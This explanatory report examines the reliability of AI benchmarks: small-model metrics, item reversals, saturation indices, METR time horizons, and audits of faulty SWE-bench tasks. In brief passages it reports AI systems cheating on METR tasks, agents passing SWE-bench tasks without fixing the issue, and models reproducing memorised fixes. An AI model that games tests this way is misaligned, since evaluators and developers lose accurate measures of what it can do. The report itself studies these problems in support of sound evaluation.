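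A small model may improve at a task long before it can complete it. Suppose a maths answer is ten tokens (chunks of text) long, and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. Its chance of producing the whole answer is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If further training raises the probability to 0.7 per token, the chance of a complete answer is still only 2.8%. On 20 such problems, both versions would probably score zero, even though the second is better at predicting the answer.

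A continuous metric can pick up this improvement. Heineman and colleagues use bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower scores are better. If each token in the example is four bytes long, the score falls from 0.25 to about 0.13. The table shows the effect of replacing pass/fail scores with bits per byte. Its ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and its decision accuracies are for using models with 150 million parameters to predict how those larger models rank.

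| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, pass/fail | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, pass/fail | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
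| MMLU (academic subjects) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The gains are greatest in maths and code, where small models hardly ever succeed. However, Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same metric for small and large models. The 90.0% for Minerva MATH therefore means that bits per byte in small models predict bits per byte in large ones, but a developer usually wants to know which large model will solve more problems.

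Magnusson and colleagues tested that directly, using the probability of the correct answer for the small models and pass/fail scores for the large ones. On the two code benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from little better than chance to about 80%. On two maths benchmarks it stayed close to chance, and it passed 80% only when they used the continuous metric for the large models as well. The large models, with 1 billion parameters, may have scored so near the floor in maths that their pass/fail order was mostly noise. The evidence that continuous metrics predict real success is good for short programs and weak for maths. These metrics also become less useful as the small models approach the size of the large ones, where plain accuracy tended to give better decisions.

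*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how a team used these methods while developing a family of open language models. The team analysed which benchmarks give any signal for models of up to 1 billion parameters and found substitute metrics for that scale. They dropped benchmarks that were too noisy to guide decisions, and removed others from the average when their noise dominated it.

The way evaluators run a test can greatly affect how small models rank. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes six Norwegian models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on a different text collection. Two ways of running the same classification tasks ranked the six largely in reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.6. If there were no ties, the two setups disagreed about 12 of the 15 pairs. The paper proposes three checks for choosing a setup. Scores should rise as training continues,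 they should be clearly above random guessing, and the ranking of the models should become stable late in training. If scores are not clearly above random guessing, the test as run is probably too hard to separate the models, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

### When weaker models do better on an item

The response models above assume that a stronger system is always more likely to get an item right. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, check this for each item with a method called BSDProbe. They rank six models by their overall score on a benchmark and ask each model every question 20 times. Their main series is Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each item, they plot the share of right answers along the series and fit the closest curve that never falls.

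The fitted curve gives the item's position and width. The position is the point in the series of models where half of the total improvement has occurred, and the width is how much of the series the middle half of the improvement takes up. An item where success jumps from 10% to 90% between two neighbouring models is narrow and separates those two very well. A third measure is how strongly the answers support the estimated position and width. It is low if the improvement is small or uncertain, or if the stronger models still give scattered answers.

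On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the fitted curve was flat for 62% of the items. Those items showed no improvement, so they didn't help put the Qwen3 models in the expected order.

The fourth measure detects reversals, such as a small model answering an item correctly 18 times out of 20 and a larger one only 4 times. BSDProbe flags the item if drops that large would occur less than about 5% of the time, assuming the true chance of success never falls along the series. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a series of Qwen2.5 models and with a mixed series from several developers.

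| Benchmark | Flagged, Qwen3 | Flagged, Qwen2.5 | Flagged, mixed series |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| TriviaQA | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| PopQA | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

The rule could flag up to about 5% of items by chance, so the figures for MATH are not much of a concern. But it flags around half the items in GPQA, the graduate-level science test, in each of the three series. Hu and colleagues found duplicate options and wrong reference answers when they examined some of the flagged items, but they present only one case per benchmark and give no count. A flagged item isn't necessarily faulty, because reversals can also come from scoring errors or from models that specialise in different subjects. Weak models might cause some as well. If a small model that can't answer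 the question tends to choose option B, it will do very well on items where B is correct, and a better model that tries to work out the answer may do worse.

Even without knowing the cause, an evaluator should be careful about using GPQA to rank models of this size, because on about half of its items a higher-ranked model does worse than a lower-ranked one by more than chance would explain. The results don't extend to frontier systems, which are far stronger than any model in the Qwen series. Which items are flagged also depends on which models make up the series. When Hu and colleagues kept the weakest and strongest Qwen3 models and only one in between, the new flags matched the original ones on 66% to 95% of items, depending on the benchmark and the model they kept.

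Hu and colleagues used the item profiles to build shorter tests of 100 items. On PopQA, items chosen with the Qwen3 series separated the same Qwen3 models about six times as widely as the full benchmark did. Items chosen with the mixed series separated them 3.3 times as widely, which is still a large gain. The drop suggests that a good part of the sixfold gain came from choosing and testing the items with the same models.

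### Where the response models can mislead

The two- and three-parameter models represent a system's performance with one ability, θ. If an agent is strong in Python and weak in Go, a single θ for coding falls somewhere in between and describes neither well. Hofmann and colleagues tried models with several abilities, and a single model for all six benchmarks, but both worked worse than a separate one-ability model for each benchmark. This doesn't show that each benchmark measures only one ability, because estimating several takes data from many more systems. Li and colleagues attribute the very poor fit of an earlier method to its attempt to estimate up to 15 abilities from 395 AI models. Their own one-ability models had acceptable or good fit on all five benchmarks. But the researchers had already removed the items that were only weakly related to the total score, so they checked fit only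 on the items most likely to fit.

Calibration also treats each system as a separate source of evidence, although many language models are variants of one another. In one experiment, Li and colleagues set aside 321 models from the Mixtral family, out of about 3,600 models in total. If a family shares training data, its members will tend to miss the same questions, and the item difficulties will be less certain than the number of models suggests. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking one model the same question many times measures that model better but adds no new system to the calibration.

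The most important limitation for frontier systems is that evaluators estimate an item's difficulty only from systems they have already tested. If none of those systems solved an item, the data show that it is hard but not how hard. Hofmann and colleagues explain that all such items end up with effectively the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a new, stronger system would soon reach these items and have no way to choose between them. The standard error would look as trustworthy as any other, because the formula treats the difficulties as known.

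Some evidence suggests that calibrations become less accurate over time even before that point. Li and colleagues calibrated their ARC items on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The error in predicted accuracy grew only from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points, so the old calibration was still usable for these models. But these were all open models from a public leaderboard, and a frontier system that outperforms every calibration model is a harder case. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the response models regularly with results from newer systems.

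## Detect when a test no longer separates the strongest systems

Refitting a response model doesn't help once the newest systems solve nearly every item, because the items provide almost no information about those systems. Evaluators need to notice when a benchmark has reached this point, often using only a public leaderboard. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) devised a check that needs only the leaderboard scores and the number of items, and applied it to 60 language model benchmarks.

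### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. The ceiling is the highest score models can reach in practice, which may be well below 100% if some tasks are faulty. If the best models tie at a score that leaves room for improvement, the benchmark has stagnated instead. In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended when new kinds of model raised the top scores.

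A team that drops a stagnated benchmark may lose a test that would have separated next year's systems. If the benchmark is saturated instead, waiting won't help, and the team needs harder tasks.

The definition of saturation leaves out human performance because human scores are often missing or inconsistent, and models that have all passed the human level can still differ from one another. Saturation doesn't always mean the benchmark is flawed. If the benchmark was a valid measure, a tie near the ceiling may mean the models have mastered the task, and the benchmark can still serve as a minimum requirement for new systems.

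### An index from leaderboard scores

The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise in that gap. Call their scores *s*₁ and *s*₅, and the number of items *n*. The calculation starts by shrinking *n* to an effective number of items:

n_eff = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default

With this default, 10,000 items count as 100. The standard error of the gap then has the usual form for two independent percentages:

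SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised range, R, and the index follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

If the five models tie exactly, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high at an index of 0.9 or more, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

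Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, the best model scores 80.9%, and the fifth-best scores 78.0%. The table shows the result with the default setting and with all 500 items counted in full.

| | Default (α = 0.5) | Full size (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 12.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Normalised range, R | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Index | 0.94 | 0.28 |
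| Category | very high | low |

The scores are identical in both columns, but the benchmark moves from the most saturated category to the second least saturated. Akhtar and colleagues chose their default because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would have had tiny standard errors and therefore very low indices. The 22 is useful for comparing benchmarks of different sizes, but it doesn't estimate how many of the 500 items are independent.

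When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category, although most of the others moved only to a neighbouring one. Their ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. So the index is useful for sorting candidate benchmarks from more to less saturated, but the category assigned to any one of them means little.

For a single benchmark, a confidence interval is more informative. With all 500 items counted, the 2.9-point gap between the first and fifth models has a 95% interval from −2.1 to 7.9, so the scores don't establish that the first model is better, even though an index of 0.28 counts as low saturation.

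The index also depends on the fifth-ranked model's score. If four models tied at 80.9% and the fifth scored 70%, the default index would be 0.48, or moderate, even though the benchmark couldn't separate the top four. This may partly explain why fewer than half of the benchmarks kept their category when Akhtar and colleagues used the top three models instead of the top five.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so every benchmark automatically meets the second condition for saturation. A high index therefore can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, and the evaluator has to look at the scores themselves. If five models are tied at 96% on a well-made test, they have probably saturated it, whereas a tie at 35% probably means they have stagnated.

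The payment company choosing a coding agent doesn't need the index, because it has only three candidates and can compare their results directly.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, and added widely cited benchmarks from academic papers. They then kept the text-only benchmarks that had public documentation, clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards, and dropped any from the developers' reports that appeared in fewer than five of those reports. Finally, they added benchmarks of underrepresented types, such as multilingual tests, which brought the sample to 60.

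Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. That count depends on the default setting. Using the full number of items would lower every index, so fewer benchmarks would qualify. Some of the 29 may also have stagnated rather than saturated, and the sample probably favours popular benchmarks. "Nearly half" fairly describes well-known text benchmarks under this index, but not benchmarks in general.

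Even recent benchmarks were often saturated. The share was 42.9% among those released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included the benchmarks' other properties.

The other consistent predictor was size, with larger benchmarks less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, because more items give a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same scores. Using more items still helps when the differences between models are small, provided the items are hard enough for some of the models to fail.

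Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, perhaps because experts write harder questions. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that age could still account for part of the difference. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between open-ended answers and closed formats such as multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant to saturation than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

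Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones, and advise benchmark builders not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, because developers can train for a type of task without seeing the questions. But the evidence is very thin, since 56 of the benchmarks were public and only 4 were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%, so a large protective effect could easily go undetected.

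### A scale measured in hours

A reader who sees a score of 97% can suspect saturation, because percentages stop at 100. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports some of its results in hours, and a reader can't tell from a figure such as "12 hours" alone that the test has run out of hard tasks.

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a fitted curve gives a system an even chance of success. It reflects how hard a task the system can do rather than how long the system takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

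For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable time, an expert or researcher estimates one. The AI system then makes several attempts at each task, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, after re-scoring any in which the system cheated. For tasks of human length *t*, METR models the chance of success with a logistic curve, which can take this form:

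P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the two-parameter response model, except that the logarithm of human time replaces the fitted difficulty, and the slope varies by system instead of by item.

Suppose *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 0.6. The curve then gives the system a 70% chance on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 30% on 16-hour tasks. To find its 80% time horizon, METR solves the same equation for P = 0.8:

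80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In this example the 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes, so a small change in the slope can shift it substantially without affecting the 50% horizon.

The smooth curve also hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

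To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the system usually solves and longer ones that it usually fails. If the system solves about half of even the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at or beyond the length of those tasks. The estimate then depends on the curve shape METR assumed and on results from much shorter tasks.

### When systems reached the longest tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. The longer tasks helped at first, lowering the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

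The new tasks also changed the results for older systems. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". The table shows how the confidence intervals changed as systems approached the limit. METR published the figures down to Claude Opus 4.5 in January. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder.

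| System | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 13 |
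| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 6.5 |

The estimate for o3 is the most precise, because the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than two hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval is 66 hours, 13 times the lower end, but no task in the suite takes over 30 hours. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be real or a statistical artefact.

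A widening interval is a useful warning, but an estimate can be unreliable even when its interval is narrower. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview is proportionally half as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, yet METR was less willing to give a single figure for Mythos Preview. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks it already has, which can show how much the estimate depends on those tasks but not how the system would do on longer ones.

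### Results that move with the modelling choices

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. It had used regularisation, a common statistical technique, to penalise steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. For strong systems, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so METR had overestimated their horizons. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had been 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching 98 hours, according to the newsletter Natural 20. After the correction, the estimate was 12 hours.

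METR then tested how much other choices mattered and found, strangely, that better results could lower a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, on which the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

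Replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks METR had held back used the same slope for all systems. This suggests the suite doesn't contain enough information to estimate a separate slope for each system.

The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop merely reflects how few tasks determine the result.

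The estimates of how long tasks take humans add more uncertainty. METR's analysis suggests that one in five of its researchers' estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that look longest, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Adjusting for this noise lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by roughly 25–40%, although METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. The same noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

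The results of METR's alternative analyses generally stayed within the published confidence intervals, so they don't refute the estimates. But the result for the system nearest the limit changed much more than the others. Other evaluators can run the same test by fitting two or three reasonable models to their data and leaving out a small group of tasks. If the leader's result changes a lot while most others hardly change, the benchmark is probably running out of tasks that are hard enough for the leader.

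### Lower bounds and figures beyond the data

By May 2026, METR could give only a lower bound for the time horizon of the strongest system it had tested, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It reported "at least 16 hours", which it described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person that long. METR added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

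A lower bound supports fewer claims than an estimate. It can show that a system has passed a threshold of, say, eight hours, if the evidence for that threshold is good, but not how far the system is ahead of another. If two systems both have horizons of "at least 16 hours", one could be several times better than the other, and plotting both at 16 on a chart would make it look as if progress had stopped.

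People also fill the gap with figures that nobody has measured. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that gives the most powerful available models time horizons of 30 to 40 hours. Todd estimated this from Anthropic's internal index of general capability, assuming that the relationship between such an index and time horizons continues past the point where METR could check it. Time Horizon 1.1 can't confirm the result because it has no task over 30 hours.

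Claims about the rate of progress have held up better than claims about any one system. The November blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's own adjustment for noise lowered them. If the human times are systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. But changing the tasks can affect some systems more than others, and the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 did shorten the doubling time.

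Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always reflect equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots of this relationship alongside the horizons, especially when a suite gains longer tasks.

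METR has since added such tasks. It published new results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. If METR counted only useful designs, every model would score zero and the task would have stagnated. It could not separate the models until they improved or METR used a finer scoring scale.

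METR has also tried a finer scale, the "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which an AI system and human workers achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where any further gain in speed counts. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The contest leaves the strongest models plenty of room to improve, but it can't separate GPT-5 from Claude Opus 4.1. The conversion into dollars also relies on a very uncertain estimate that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain.

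## Check the tasks and the grading for errors

Sometimes the strongest systems stop improving on a benchmark because the tasks they still fail are faulty. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing bugs in real software, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults in most of the hard tasks the company audited.

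### What can be wrong with a task

Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The system gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a change to the code). The benchmark then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes on the old code and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Developers usually wrote the first set to confirm one particular fix, so a different fix can be correct and still fail.

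In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so they reject a correct patch that uses any other function name. In a task from the maths library sympy, the original developer fixed three bugs at once. The prompt is underspecified because it describes only one of them, while the tests check all three. Evaluators can fix either mismatch by loosening the tests or adding the missing requirement to the prompt.

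Tests can also accept incomplete work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a curve-fitting function whose tests only use data where both variables have missing values. An incorrect patch passed because the tests didn't cover the other cases.

A misleading prompt leads the system to do the wrong thing. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a data-analysis task that told the system to use one file while the reference solution read another. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch. Tu and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders know their own solution so well that they take its unstated choices for granted.

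Question-and-answer benchmarks have a simpler fault, a wrong answer in the key.

### Which tasks to review, and who decides

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) points out that reading every item in a benchmark of that size is impractical. Auditors usually start with the tasks that strong systems fail, because overly strict tests and missing requirements cause failures. But tests that accept incomplete work are mostly found in tasks that systems pass, so an audit should sample those too.

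Suppose three systems attempt a 500-task benchmark. All three fail 60 tasks, all three pass 300, and they get different results on 140. Reviewers read 40 tasks from each group. They find faults in 16 of the tasks that every system failed, 8 of those with different results, and 2 of those that every system passed. The estimate for the whole benchmark is

60 × 16/40 + 140 × 8/40 + 300 × 2/40 = 67 faulty tasks, or about 13%

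Reviewing only the tasks that every system failed would have given 40%. If the payment company were using this benchmark to rank its three candidates, it would want reviewers to spend most of their time on the 140 tasks where results differed, since the others don't affect the ranking.

Reviewers also need a written definition of a faulty task. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) defines tests as too strict if they would reject a reasonable, correct fix by a competent developer who knows the project and has read the issue but hasn't seen the tests or the original fix. Borderline cases can still substantially change the number of tasks counted as faulty. In one earlier audit, reviewers counted a task as faulty because the issue mentioned negative hours but the tests also checked negative minutes, which many developers would have handled without being told.

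The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers should depend on the purpose of the review. Suppose three reviewers check each task, and each misses 30% of faulty tasks and wrongly objects to 20% of sound ones, independently of the others. If one objection is enough to remove a task, only 2.7% of the faulty tasks survive, but the review also removes 49% of the sound ones. Under a majority vote, 22% of the faulty tasks survive and the review removes 10% of the sound ones. A team building a benchmark from a large pool can use the first rule because it has tasks to spare, but the rule doesn't work for estimating how much of an existing benchmark is faulty, because it would count about half of the sound tasks as faulty.

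### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used the stricter rule to build SWE-bench Verified. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test each applicant. Three developers then rated every task from 0 to 3 on two questions, whether the issue was underspecified and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for the issue text and 61.1% for the tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in total.

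OpenAI and the SWE-bench team picked 500 of the tasks left after screening. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new set. Scores rose even among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

In June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that between 5% and 10% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were still faulty. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 tasks that none of the five best leaderboard submissions had solved. They reviewed 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, or 10% if tasks that only one or two submissions had solved are included. They used a strict standard to get an upper bound.

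OpenAI's audit of February 2026 gave a higher figure. It covered 138 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI judged 59.4% of the tasks faulty, which is 82 tasks:

- 49 had tests that required a particular implementation.
- 26 had tests that checked for behaviour the issue didn't describe.
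- 7 had other problems.

OpenAI's summary describes all of the 59.4% as having tests that reject correct work, but the breakdown clearly supports this only for the first two groups, which make up 54.3%.

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's upper figure, even if none of the other 362 tasks is faulty. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between OpenAI's 59.4% and Brand and Denain's 14 faulty tasks out of 40, because the 95% confidence interval for the latter runs from about 22% to 50%. All five leading submissions had also failed Brand and Denain's tasks, so those tasks should have contained more faults, if anything. OpenAI's reviewers probably looked harder or applied a different standard. The 59.4% comes from tasks on which a strong model struggled, so it shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark.

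The number of faults that got past three reviewers also suggests that their mistakes were not independent. A requirement that seems obvious to one reviewer who has seen the original fix may seem obvious to the others too.

OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the fixes. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. To find more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change along with a comment in the code, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another task and its fix when given only the task's ID.

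GPT-5 had access to the answers during this questioning and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks and then reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples are convincing evidence that models from three developers had been exposed to some of the solutions. But OpenAI gives no count for each model, so the examples don't show how many points memorization added to any score. Memorization is particularly useful on tasks with overly strict tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the arbitrary choice the tests require.

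### Why the same faults matter more for stronger systems

For a benchmark with *n* tasks, *k* of them faulty, a system that scores *s* fails n(1 − s) tasks. The largest share of those failures that the faulty tasks could explain is

largest share = k / (n(1 − s))

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which means it failed 334 tasks. The 82 faulty tasks could explain at most about 25% of those failures, so they hardly affected what the benchmark showed about GPT-4o. But the best systems fail far fewer tasks. A system that scores 80.9% fails only about 95, and the same 82 faulty tasks could explain up to 86% of those failures.

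These are upper bounds because they assume that a system fails every faulty task and would have passed all of them with a fair test. Neither assumption is likely to be true. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. If all of those were among the 82, and the system scoring 80.9% solved the same number, at most 51 of its failures, or 53%, could be on faulty tasks. The system might have failed some of those 51 even with a fair test. The bounds cover only the faults that OpenAI found, so further faults among the 362 tasks it didn't audit would raise them.

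Tests that accept incomplete work, by contrast, matter more for weak systems, because wrongly passed tasks can be a larger share of their passes. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, earlier researchers found that agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or about 26, without fixing the issue. Those tasks could make up 16% of the passes of a system that scores 33.2%, but under 7% for one that scores 80.9%. Evaluators should therefore worry less about lenient tests and more about strict ones as the systems they test get stronger.

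### SWE-Bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that leading models solved about 23% of the new benchmark's tasks at release, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%.

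OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed those tasks separately. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion from the prompt, the tests and the original fix before they saw the filter's analysis. OpenAI sent their disagreements for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

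OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The reviews differed most on tests that accept incomplete work, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Both groups saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed or how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken. The engineers' most common label for a flagged task was never "not broken", which could mean that the filter was very good or that the reviewers expected to find faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the reviewers would have helped to show which.

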